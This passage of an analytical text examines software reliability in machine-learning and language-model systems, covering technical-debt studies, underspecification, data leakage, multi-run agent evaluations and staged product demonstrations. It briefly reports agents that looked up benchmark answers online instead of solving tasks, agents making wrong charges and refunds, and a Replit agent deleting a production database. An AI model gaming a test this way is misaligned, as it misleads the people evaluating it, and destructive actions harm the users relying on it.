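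Bhatia and colleagues applied this method to 318 machine-learning projects and 318 other projects, all written in Python. The machine-learning projects had about twice the density of admitted debt, and their developers added it 140 times faster and removed it 3.7 times faster. This study became the standard evidence that machine-learning code carries more debt than other code.

*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, January 2026) reports a replication with 159 projects in each of three groups: machine-learning projects from Bhatia and colleagues' collection, other software from a new GitHub search, and a newly added group of projects built on or for large language models since November 2022.

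| | Language-model projects | Machine-learning projects | Other software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comments flagged as admitting a shortcut | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median days before the first one | 492 | 204 | 1,005 |
| Median days that one lasted | 553 | 401 | 776 |
| Share later removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| Share removed, counting only the first in each file | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

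The gap between machine learning and other software has shrunk from a factor of 2 to 1.27. Language-model projects are almost level with machine-learning ones, even though they are younger. Selvanayagam and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which fit the data. Language-model projects may take on debt faster and have caught up within three years, or they may benefit from tools and habits that earlier machine-learning teams developed.

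The 492 debt-free days seem to support the second explanation, but the timing figures look unreliable. In the same study, the median file in a language-model project goes 1,144 days before its first admitted shortcut. A project that began in November 2022 was at most about 1,100 days old when the researchers finished collecting data in early November 2025. Either some of the code is older than the projects were supposed to be, or the calculation is wrong, and either problem could also affect the 492-day figure.

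The corresponding median for machine-learning files was 10 days in Bhatia and colleagues' study and 441 days in the replication, although the projects came from the same collection. Selvanayagam and colleagues attribute the difference to the projects maturing. But what happened in a file's first weeks stays the same as the project gets older, so the median can only shift this far if many new files behave differently or many old ones have dropped out of the count.

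The most striking result is that developers almost never remove the first shortcut they admit to in a file. In language-model projects they removed 1,628 of 38,417, or 4.2%. If they removed 49.1% of all 91,046 admitted shortcuts, they must have removed about 82% of the later ones:

(0.491 × 91,046 − 1,628) / (91,046 − 38,417) ≈ 0.82.

Selvanayagam and colleagues conclude that early shortcuts become part of a file's structure, and that people later work around them. That is plausible, and the insurer's deletion line is an early shortcut that survived into production. But the difference between 4% and 82% is very large for that explanation alone. Part of it may come from the counting, for instance if rewording a comment is recorded as removing one and adding another. Other software has the same 4.2%, so the pattern isn't specific to machine learning.

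The study also found that large code changes tend to leave the longest-lasting shortcuts. Copying a whole notebook into a live system at once would be such a change.

### What developers of language-model software admit to

Selvanayagam and colleagues read 377 flagged comments from the language-model projects to see what the shortcuts were about. They discarded 166 that didn't admit any shortcut and 68 that were too vague to classify, many of them just the word "TODO". Of the 143 that remained, 32 did not fit any existing category, so the team added three types of debt.

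*Model-stack workaround debt* (9 comments) is a temporary fix for something missing or faulty in third-party software around a model. One comment reads "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3". A tokenizer splits text into the pieces a model processes, and developers need it for tasks such as measuring a prompt's length. Without the official one, they have to use an approximation and replace it later.

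*Model dependency debt* (16 comments) is code that must wait for a new version of someone else's library. The comment "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated" marks a temporary substitute for a feature missing from Accelerate, a library for running models on several processors. If nobody checks for the update, the substitute stays in the code.

*Performance optimisation debt* (7 comments) is code that works but uses expensive hardware inefficiently. One comment is "TODO: optimize with triton kernels". Triton is a language for writing fast programs for graphics processors. Most application developers can't do this work, so they put it off.

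The 32 comments make up 22.4% of those classified. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 16% to 30%, and the order of the three types could easily change. Workarounds and waiting for libraries are also common in ordinary software, but it seems new for the missing part to belong so often to a model provider or to a library that changes every few weeks.

Selvanayagam and colleagues assigned the comments to stages of work. Deployment and monitoring accounted for 30%, pretraining (the initial training of a large model) for 23%, data preparation for 10%, evaluation for 8%, and alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) for 4%. The remaining 24% or so concerned shared parts such as logging. Bhatia and colleagues had found most debt in data preparation and model building, so debt appears to have shifted towards deployment and monitoring.

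These shares depend on how much code each stage has, which the study doesn't report. Of the 159 language-model projects, 101 were infrastructure or tools, including software for running models, and such projects naturally contain a lot of deployment code. The low figure for evaluation may be a bad sign, because a team that has written no tests has no test code to put a "TODO" in, and most of the agent teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no formal benchmark. Selvanayagam and colleagues instead take the low figure to mean that teams can change evaluation code quickly at little risk.

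For *PromptDebt*, Aljohani and Do hand-labelled 998 flagged comments in an older set of files, from January 2024, that use language models through services such as OpenAI's. Prompts were the most common subject specific to language models, but only 66 comments were about them, such as "TODO Figure out how to create system prompt". Another 45 concerned settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, 43 concerned frameworks such as LangChain, 21 concerned cost, and 6 concerned training a model further or choosing examples for it. The other 817 comments (82%) were about none of these subjects.

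Some of the prompt comments describe experiments that the developer never finished. One developer had filled a prompt with invented examples and left a note to replace them with real ones. If the insurer left such examples in its prompt, its model would learn to recognize suspicious claims from ones the analyst had made up.

Aljohani and Do report that 54% of the admitted debt was in files that use only OpenAI's services, but those files also had 58% of all comments, so they had slightly less debt per comment than average. Aljohani and Do also call instruction-based prompts the most prone to debt, because these made up 39% of the cases they classified. Without knowing how many prompts of each type developers write, nobody can tell whether instructions cause more debt or are just more common.

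### How much the comments can tell

The detector makes too many mistakes to support fine comparisons. In the hand-checked sample, 44% of the comments it flagged (166 of 377) were false positives. If that rate holds throughout, the true density in language-model projects is about 2.2% instead of 3.95%. Selvanayagam and colleagues didn't check the other two groups by hand. If only 20% of the flagged comments in other software were false positives, the true density there would be 0.8 × 3.23% ≈ 2.6%, which is higher than in language-model projects. A lower error rate in other software is quite possible, because developers have mostly trained such detectors on comments from conventional software.

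The density also depends on which comments researchers count. Aljohani and Do used the same detector plus a list of keywords and found 1.77% in language-model code, less than half the rate in the 2026 study. They had first removed duplicates, licence notices and other irrelevant text, which cut 1.3 million comments to about 341,000. If they had divided by the original number, the density would have been under 0.5%. Researchers can compare groups cleaned in the same way, but a figure such as 4% means little by itself.

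Public projects may also differ from companies' live systems. Selvanayagam and colleagues studied only the main version of open-source Python projects, so they missed experiments that developers kept in separate branches. A company's private code may be tidier because engineers review it, or rougher because no outsider reads it. Repositories also don't record what happened to users, so readers can't tell from these counts whether projects with more admitted debt fail more often.

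A more basic limit is that a comment records only what a developer noticed and was willing to write down, so careful teams can look worse than careless ones. The insurer's analyst saw nothing wrong with the line that deleted incomplete claims and left no comment above it, so the line did not count toward the notebook's admitted debt. A comment such as "TODO: decide what to do with these in live use" would have raised the density of admitted debt, but it would also have given the engineer who copied the cells a reason to ask about the line.

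## Experiments that repeat runs and change conditions

A short experiment would expose the line of code that deleted the insurer's incomplete claims, which had no comment to count. An engineer could take 100 old claims, blank the diagnosis code on ten of them, run the nightly script, and find that only 90 reach either the payment system or a handler. This experiment changes one condition on purpose and measures the result. Other experiments repeat the run unchanged to find out how much the result varies on its own. The usual held-out test does neither, since it measures a model once, on data much like the training data.

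### Models that tie on the test

Training usually starts from random weights. A number called the *random seed* determines these weights, so repeating the training on the same data with another seed produces a slightly different model. Developers tend to treat such models as interchangeable if their scores on held-out data match.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a training procedure can return many models that score alike on the held-out test but behave differently in use. They call such a procedure *underspecified*, and compare it to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions and gives no reason to prefer one.

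The insurer's formula shows how this happens. Suppose that in the old claims the North hospital group always used an electronic form and every other hospital used paper. The model has one feature for the group and one for the form, each 1 or 0, and the two are equal on every old claim. The usual training method changes each weight in proportion to its feature, so it changes these two weights by the same amount at every step. The difference between their random starting values therefore remains at the end of training.

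Handlers refused more claims from North, so training has to bring the two weights to a total of −2. One seed starts them at −0.6 and 0.6, and the other starts them at 0.6 and −0.6. With either seed, training subtracts 1 from each weight. Suppose the two models are otherwise identical.

| | Seed A | Seed B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on the North group | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Weight on the electronic form | −0.4 | −1.6 |
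| Effect on an old claim from North | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Score of a paper claim from another group | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Same claim after that group adopts the electronic form | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Score of an electronic claim from North | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Same claim if North goes back to paper | 0.78 | 0.92 |

The held-out test can't distinguish the two models because it contains only the old combinations of group and form. Once hospitals change their forms, the models differ on which claims pass the cautious threshold of 0.9. Model B even pays a doubtful claim because it arrived on paper.

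An engineer could spot two identical features in a formula this small. Random starting weights are also normally closer to zero than 0.6. But a neural network may have millions of weights and many near-ties of this kind, which nobody can list.

D'Amour and colleagues used *stress tests*, which run a model on inputs designed to reveal such differences. A stratified test measures accuracy separately for each group of cases. A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as photographs with added noise. A contrastive test changes one detail of a single input and checks whether the output changes as it should. For the insurer, a contrastive test that changes only the form would find the problem in minutes. A stratified test by hospital group would miss it, because the two models agree on every old claim.

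The team at Google trained models repeatedly for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. In all four areas, models with matching held-out scores differed on the stress tests. Because only the arbitrary choices changed, they must have caused these differences. If every seed had done equally badly, the fault would lie in the data, as with a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Training that model with more seeds would not help, because the ink marks predicted the right answer in both the training data and the held-out test.

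Programmers often fix the random seed so that a notebook gives the same result each time, but the seed they fix is an arbitrary choice. A team could instead train 20 models with different seeds and keep one that passes the stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues found signs that requiring models to pass such tests need not lower the held-out score. The team still has to think of the right tests in advance. At the insurer, for example, somebody would have to foresee that a hospital might change its form.

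These experiments show that the problem is common in serious training procedures. They don't measure how many failures it causes in deployed systems, because the researchers chose the stress tests. They also cover only models that a team trains itself. An insurer that rents a language model can't retrain it with another seed, though it can still run stress tests on it.

### Test scores that were too high

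An underspecified model's held-out score is accurate for data like the held-out set. *Data leakage* makes the score itself wrong, because the model had information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. Suppose the insurer's old records include the number of days each handler took to decide. Refusals take longer, since the handler has to write a letter, so the number of days predicts the decision very well. When a new claim arrives, that field is empty because no handler has looked at the claim yet.

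Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) sorted such errors into eight kinds in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. The second column applies them to the insurer.

| Kind of leakage | How it could happen at the insurer |
| --- | --- |
| No separate test data | The analyst measures accuracy on the training claims |
| Preparing training and test data together | The average that replaces missing ages includes the test claims |
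| Choosing features with the test data in view | The analyst picks the diagnosis codes that best separate paid from refused claims in the whole file |
| Duplicates | Copies of one refused claim land in both sets |
| Features that real use would lack | The model receives the handler's decision time |
| Testing on the past | The model trains on March claims and predicts February's |
| Related cases in both sets | Two bills from one hospital stay land on opposite sides |
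| Test data unlike the real cases | The test omits claims without a diagnosis code |

The analyst made the last of these errors by deleting incomplete rows before measuring the 95%. The duplicates that the claims team deleted much later would also have inflated the figure if some copies had been in the test data.

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 20 reviews in which researchers had looked for errors in their own fields' use of machine learning. The reviews covered 17 fields, from genomics to computer security, and found errors affecting 329 papers. The eleven reviews that state how many papers they examined found errors in 297 of 487, or 61%. That rate can't be generalized to science as a whole, because people are more likely to review a literature they already distrust, and a review that finds nothing wrong is less likely to be in such a collection.

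Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed predictions of civil war. Researchers in that field believed that complex models did far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that uses the same formula as the insurer's model. Four of the 12 papers they checked had errors, and only those four claimed a large advantage for complex models. With the leakage corrected, the complex models did not do meaningfully better. Flexible models may exploit small leaks better than a simple weighted sum does, which would explain why all the errors made them look better.

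Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, and running the published code again would only have repeated them. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose "model info sheets", on which researchers must justify their claim that no information leaked. They conclude that the sheets would have revealed each civil-war error, but they had already found the errors by then, and a researcher who doesn't suspect a leak may also miss it when filling in the sheet.

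Their survey deliberately leaves out commercial products. A company has one advantage over a scientist because its model is eventually used on real cases, where the inflated score stops mattering. The insurer would soon notice a feature that is always empty, but it would have more trouble noticing duplicates because handlers never see the claims that the system pays.

Agents can cause a new form of leakage by looking for the answers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) reports 21,730 test runs of agents on nine benchmarks. Language models then searched the logs for odd behaviour. Some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, instead of solving the task.

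Researchers at Princeton later found the same behaviour when they tested agents on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web, reading files and running code. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that the correct answers were in a file in a folder the agents could open. Other file paths contained the benchmark's name, so the agents could work out what to search for, and some went straight to a copy of the answers online. The team cleaned the files and blocked the websites before publishing its final results.

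### Running the same task five times

The Princeton tests were part of the study in which Rabanser and colleagues measured agents' consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, the four parts of reliability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Besides GAIA, they used τ-bench, in which an agent acts as an airline's customer-service worker and deals with a simulated customer. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

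Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then had a language model rewrite each instruction the way a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations and typos. They also changed the format of dates and field names, and made some of the agent's tools fail. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, and had another model check the records for broken rules.

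Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time. If an agent solves a task in a share p of its runs, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². The agent's score C is the average over all T tasks:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)².

Suppose two agents each handle 80% of the insurer's claims correctly. Agent A solves the same 80% of claims on every run and fails the rest. Each solved claim contributes (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1 and each failed claim contributes (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1, so its score is 1. Agent B solves each claim on 80% of runs. Each claim contributes (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, so its score is 0.36.

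Agent A fails on the same claims each time, like the model that failed only on bills from foreign hospitals, so the insurer can send those claims to handlers. Agent B can make mistakes on any claim, but repeated runs can correct them, which its score doesn't show. If the insurer runs B five times on each claim and takes the majority answer, that answer is right 94% of the time, provided the runs fail independently. Five runs cost five times as much, and they don't change A's answers. Repetition also works much better for an agent that only answers "pay" or "check" than for one that sends out refunds as it goes.

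An agent can also be consistent and still perform poorly. The least accurate agent on Princeton's tracker solves 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, because it fails consistently.

On the tracker, which averages the two benchmarks, outcome consistency (C) ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, the share of tasks on which two runs disagree is 0.625 × (1 − C), so a second attempt ends differently from the first on 8% to 28% of tasks.

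Older figures for these agents look much worse. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first draft, gave scores from 30% to 75%. The draft's formula mistakenly gave 0 to any task with a mixed result, so agent B would have scored 0 instead of 0.36. In effect, the old figures are the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The corrected formula gives scores that are slightly too high. Five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, so an agent with a 50% chance of success scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, and agent B would typically score about 0.49.

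### What improved and what barely did

Accuracy rose steeply over the two years of model releases, but reliability rose much less. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the study, were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the fixed procedures in τ-bench's airline tasks may make consistent behaviour easier than GAIA's open-ended web searches do.

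Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. Agents usually took the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes the record of a run harder to audit even when the answer is right. In the tracker, the four most accurate agents also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, from 0.81 to 0.87. Calling consistency "low" is therefore a judgement about what a service needs, and the newer results don't rule out that consistency rises with accuracy among the most accurate agents.

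Models became much better at obeying rules. The worst agent on the tracker broke no rules in 67% of tasks, and the best broke none in 99%. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which would concern an insurer. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the damage done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically in the remaining 1%.

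*Calibration* improved too. A well-calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. But an agent could report 80% on every claim, be right on 80% of them, and give the insurer no help in choosing which to check. That takes *discrimination*, the ability to give higher confidence to the tasks it gets right, and progress there was uneven. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the agents score between 0.54 and 0.75. The most accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.54, so its confidence is almost useless for deciding which answers to trust.

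Agents scored nearly perfectly in a test with broken tools, but the test was easier than its 20% fault rate suggests. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of tool calls. In their published code outline, the testing software then retries each faulty call up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. A fault reaches the agent only if all three retries fail, which happens on 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 2% of calls. The scores therefore don't show how an agent would behave during an hour-long outage.

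Rewording the instructions lowered accuracy more. An agent that solves 80% of tasks as written and 68% after rewording scores 68/80 = 0.85, and scores on the tracker range from 0.76 to 0.96. Several models lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA, where an agent that slightly misreads a question may start a different web search and move further from the answer with each step. The airline's procedures leave an agent fewer ways to go wrong. A demonstration with a few practised prompts would not show these drops.

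### Results from newer models

Researchers have also begun to repeat runs on the several generations of models released since then. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers ran each question six times and estimated how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row.

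| Model | Right on one try | Right on all four tries at one question | Right on all sixteen tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 80.7% | 49.7% |

GPT-6.2 Astra behaves much like agent A. If its misses fell at random, it would get all four tries right only 0.978⁴ ≈ 91% of the time. It actually does so 97.5% of the time, so it mostly fails the same questions every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on sixteen tries came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants, so a team can't easily describe the type of case a model fails and send those cases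 to a person.

Progress was fast, at least on this test. Claude Fable 5.2 got all sixteen right about 74% of the time, compared with about 50% for the version before it. The gain is evidence against the idea that reliability stays flat while capability grows. But the test used single questions without tools, and an agent that takes 30 steps has many more chances to make a mistake. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model from the spring of 2026 had failed, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary questions.

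The standard is high for people as well. Human volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, worse than the best models, and they had only one try at each question rather than sixteen.

How long a model reasons before it answers also made a large difference. Gemini 4 Carbon got all sixteen right 63% of the time on its low setting and 80.5% on its high one. A team that shows managers the high setting but launches with the low one to save money is releasing a less reliable system than the one it demonstrated. But more reasoning lowered accuracy in most runs of the earlier agent tests that Narayanan reports, so a team needs to test the setting it will use.

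*Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (Li, 2026) tested a system already in service, which answers questions from a company's product documentation, by asking it 739 questions ten times each. The system found the right page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, but on all ten attempts for only 50.9%. For the 18.5% where it succeeded on only some attempts, whether a user's question led to the right page was partly luck. The runs often diverged at the start, when the agent sent out a different number of searches. The wording of the answers varied much more than their meaning, so users may notice less inconsistency than these figures suggest. The experiment covers one system at one company, but it needs no special equipment, and few of the teams in the interview studies described doing anything like it.

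### Whether better models make this unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy unless accuracy is perfect. A model that is always right is also consistent, but two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in different ways, as agents A and B do. Better models are unlikely to remove the need for separate measurement, because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

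In their post, they estimate that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before its consistency stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that level. At 1,000 claims a day, 99% accuracy means ten mistakes a day, 99.9% means one, and 99.999% means one every 100 days. The insurer could probably tolerate one unpredictable mistake a day if each cost a few hundred euros. A hospital or a bank might not, so the threshold depends as much on the harm a mistake can do as on the model.

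They also concede that slower progress isn't necessarily slow, since extending their trend in a straight line would bring agents to full reliability in about three years. But they don't expect the trend to stay linear, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. The results from Kelly and colleagues make the optimistic view more plausible for short questions than it was when the post appeared. It is still unclear whether that view holds for long tasks with tools, because the latest models in Princeton's tracker are still GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

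Two benchmarks are limited evidence for a claim about agents in general, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. With only 26 airline tasks, one task changes an agent's accuracy by almost four percentage points. They used one harness per benchmark, and a company's own harness might make the same model more or less consistent. They also removed deliberate randomness from the models' output wherever the settings allowed it, so the same models may be less consistent in products that keep it. They respond that the work is a starting point, that they chose their measures before seeing any results, and that companies should build tests from their own cases. They also argue that such tests would have given warning of known failures, such as a Replit agent's deletion of a production database, but that is easier to claim in hindsight.

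Some products don't need consistency. A brainstorming assistant that returned the same ideas every time would score perfectly on consistency but be useless. Rabanser and colleagues say a team can leave out the measures that don't fit its product. That is sensible, but it also lets a team leave out the measures it fails.

Cost is a more practical obstacle. The 21,730 runs that Narayanan reports cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, running 500 claims five times each after a prompt edit would cost the insurer $4,600. Reading a claim should cost much less than browsing the web for an answer, but a team may still have to choose between running 500 claims once and running 100 claims five times. Running 500 once gives a more precise accuracy figure, but the team can measure consistency only by repeating claims.

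## What a demonstration or a research preview can show

Most people who decide whether to buy, fund or launch a system see a demonstration, which may be a dozen cases or a few minutes of video, rather than 500 cases run five times each. What they can conclude from it depends heavily on facts the presenters can leave out, above all the number of attempts.

### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose that a system fails on a share f of cases and that every run is independent of the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − f)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out a failure rate if it would have made the record they saw less than 5% likely. The highest rate that n clean runs leave open is therefore the solution of

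(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 20 clean runs, f is about 14%. For the dozen claims the insurer's analyst showed to managers, f is 22%, even if the analyst drew them at random and the model got them all right. Paying every claim without a model is wrong 20% of the time, so the demonstration could not have shown that the model did better.

Solving the formula for n gives the number of clean runs a team needs to support a given success rate. The last column assumes that a handler takes five minutes to check each result.

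| Success rate | Clean runs needed | Checking time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 95% | 59 | 5 hours |
| 99% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |

A single failure along the way raises the requirement for 99.9% from about 3,000 runs to about 4,700.

All this assumes that the audience sees every run. If the presenters film ten attempts and show the best, a system that succeeds only 30% of the time has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of producing at least one good take. A live performance of six such scenes would get through all of them about once in 1,400 attempts (0.3⁶ ≈ 0.07%), but with up to ten takes per scene the presenters would end up with a complete film 84% of the time.

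Suppose a viewer of a demonstration thinks the system is equally likely to have a success rate of 30% or 99%. One live success, with no retakes, should raise the viewer's confidence in the 99% rate from 50% to 77%. A film of the best of ten takes should raise it only to 51%, because a system with either rate would almost always succeed at least once in ten tries. Presenters could restore most of the lost information by publishing a count, such as "three good takes out of ten".

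Short demonstrations also make systems look more reliable than they are on long tasks. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, every step succeeds in 97% of three-step tasks, 90% of ten-step tasks and only 37% of 100-step tasks.

### When runs are not independent

The outcomes of real runs are often related. Agent A in the earlier example solves the same 80% of claims every time, so a presenter who has found one of those claims can run it 20 times without a failure but has tested only one claim. On a claim that agent A always fails, ten takes give ten failures, so the 97% figure applies only to an agent like B, whose result on the same claim varies from run to run. Repeated runs by Rabanser and colleagues showed that real agents lie between the two.

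Cases can also be related. If all 20 claims come from one hospital group, they share a format, and a system that handles them all correctly may still fail on another group's bills. Similarly, 3,000 runs without an error in March don't show that the system can handle a billing format that a hospital introduces in April.

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can overestimate or underestimate how often an agent completes a task. Suppose an agent never fails on nine tasks in ten, but on the tenth it fails each step with a probability of 10%. Its average step succeeds 99% of the time, so multiplying predicts that it will complete 90% of ten-step tasks. It actually completes 93.5%, because its errors are concentrated in one task in ten. An agent that repairs its own mistakes does better still. But an agent that misreads the task at the start may do worse at every later step, and a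 three-step demonstration would show little of the damage.

### The march of nines

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of a long wait between a good demonstration and a product. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads as early as 1986. Karpathy's own 2014 ride in a Waymo prototype needed no intervention, but by the formula above, one such ride rules out only failure rates above 95%.

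Karpathy described the work that follows a demonstration as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. He said "every single nine is the same amount of work", and thought his team had got through two or three nines in five years, with more to go.

If he is right, each round of work removes fewer mistakes than the last. At 1,000 claims a day, the insurer's second nine removes 90 mistakes a day, the third removes nine, and the fourth removes 0.9. At €300 a mistake, the fourth nine saves €270 a day, less than half of what one engineer costs, so the insurer might sensibly stop at three. A car company can't stop there, because its mistakes injure people. Karpathy therefore limits the argument to work in which failure does serious harm, and he includes serious software because one error can expose millions of people's personal records.

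The rule is a practitioner's estimate, for which he gave no measurements. The number of nines also depends on what counts as one try. Patel put human drivers at about one mistake every 400,000 miles. Matching that on ten-mile trips means succeeding on 99.9975% of them, which is between four and five nines. Counted per mile, the same driver has more than five. The effort of checking surely isn't constant, because each extra nine takes ten times as many clean runs to confirm.

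Patel doubted that other uses of AI would take as long as self-driving cars. He argued that much of the decade was spent on basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have. Moving a model into a new line of work might be more like taking a finished self-driving car to another city. He added that copies of a program are far cheaper than cars. Karpathy agreed about the cost but not the rest, because he thought language models were still too fallible for anyone to know how much of that ability came without further work.

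Results since then favour Patel, at least for short questions. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 failed less than half as often on single tries as the previous version. Three such improvements in a row would add a nine of reliability. The questions involved no tools and nobody was relying on the answers, so they are only loosely comparable to driving a car in traffic.

Karpathy also suspected that remote operators helped driverless cars more than passengers realised, though he admitted he knew nothing specific about Waymo's system. A demonstration can hide human help in the same way.

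### Tesla's video of 2016

In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a Model X that appeared to drive itself through city streets, stop at a red light and move off at a green one. In the opening caption, Tesla said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Elon Musk, the chief executive, promoted the video with the words "Tesla drives itself".

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, told lawyers in July 2022 how the company had made its video promoting self-driving. According to KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters report, the car followed a route that Tesla had chosen and mapped in three dimensions beforehand. Drivers took control during test runs, and a test car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while the team was trying to show the car parking itself. Asked whether the video showed what the Autopilot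 in customers' cars could do at the time, Elluswamy said it did not.

He explained that Tesla wanted "to portray what was possible to build into the system". That is a fair use of a demonstration. An investor or an engineer may only want to know whether something can be done, and one success on a mapped road is some evidence that it can. But a customer deciding whether to watch the road needs to know the failure rate on roads that nobody has mapped. Musk reportedly told staff that Tesla would present the video as a picture of the future, but as The Drive points out, the video's opening text describes the car in the present tense.

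Elluswamy testified in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in a Tesla in 2018. American crash investigators concluded that Huang's distraction and Autopilot's limitations had probably caused the crash, and they criticised Tesla's monitoring of drivers' attention. Their report doesn't establish that Huang had seen the video, so the case can't show that the staged demonstration led to his death. Tesla's written warnings told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, so the company was giving customers conflicting messages.

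The testimony as reported does not include the number of attempts, the figure that would matter most. Without it, nobody can tell whether the published run was typical or the best of dozens.

### Google's video of 2023

Google's December 2023 video for its Gemini model had a different fault. Google's staff had typed the prompts and supplied still pictures, as Google confirmed to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, but the video seemed to show a person talking to Gemini in front of a camera and Gemini replying aloud as things happened. The person's voice was reading out the typed prompts.

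| What viewers seemed to see | What Google's staff had supplied |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini hears a toy duck squeak and works out what it is made of | A still of the duck and a typed note that it squeaks when squeezed |
| Gemini follows a ball under three moving cups | The ball's position, stills of the swaps, and two worked examples |
| Gemini looks at a map and invents a guessing game | The rules of the game, with one wrong guess and one right one |

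Most of these details come from Google itself. On the day the video appeared, Chen (2023), a Google creative director, published the prompts in a post called *How it's Made*. He also admitted that Gemini "won't always" solve the cup puzzle and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it. Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president in charge of its chatbot, later defended the video as "completely real" because the prompts and responses were genuine and Google had disclosed that it had shortened parts.

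She was right about the answers. But a product that watches live video has to decide for itself which moment matters, when the speaker has finished and what the squeak means, and in the video people had done all of that. Engineers would have to automate that work before anyone could use the system as shown. The typed hints also made the tasks easier. Viewers thought they had seen the model make up a game, when it had played one from written rules and two examples, which is still a useful ability.

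Google's disclosure was unusually full, but it didn't correct the impression, presumably because far more people watched the video than read the post. A disclosure doesn't do much good unless it is in the demonstration itself.

A demonstration can be much more informative without being much longer. Karpathy thinks slightly better of demonstrations that the audience can try. The insurer's managers could have picked 59 claims at random from the latest month, which the analyst had never seen, and watched the model decide them all in one take. A model that is 95% accurate would make about three mistakes, and would make none only about 5% of the time. The managers would probably have been less impressed, but they could have read the mistakes and asked what each would cost.

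### ChatGPT as a research preview

When the public can use a system, its presenters lose most of their control, because users choose the inputs and see the failures. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" to get feedback and learn the system's strengths and weaknesses (OpenAI, 2022). On the same page, it acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, could fail a question in one wording and answer it in another, and usually guessed what an unclear request meant instead of asking.

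OpenAI had little idea how the public would react to ChatGPT. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that the company first gave the chatbot to testers, who weren't sure what to talk to it about. It then tried to build chatbots for particular professions but lacked the data. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, described the public release almost as a last resort and had not been sure it would work. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), some employees bet on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, hadn't noticed the launch.

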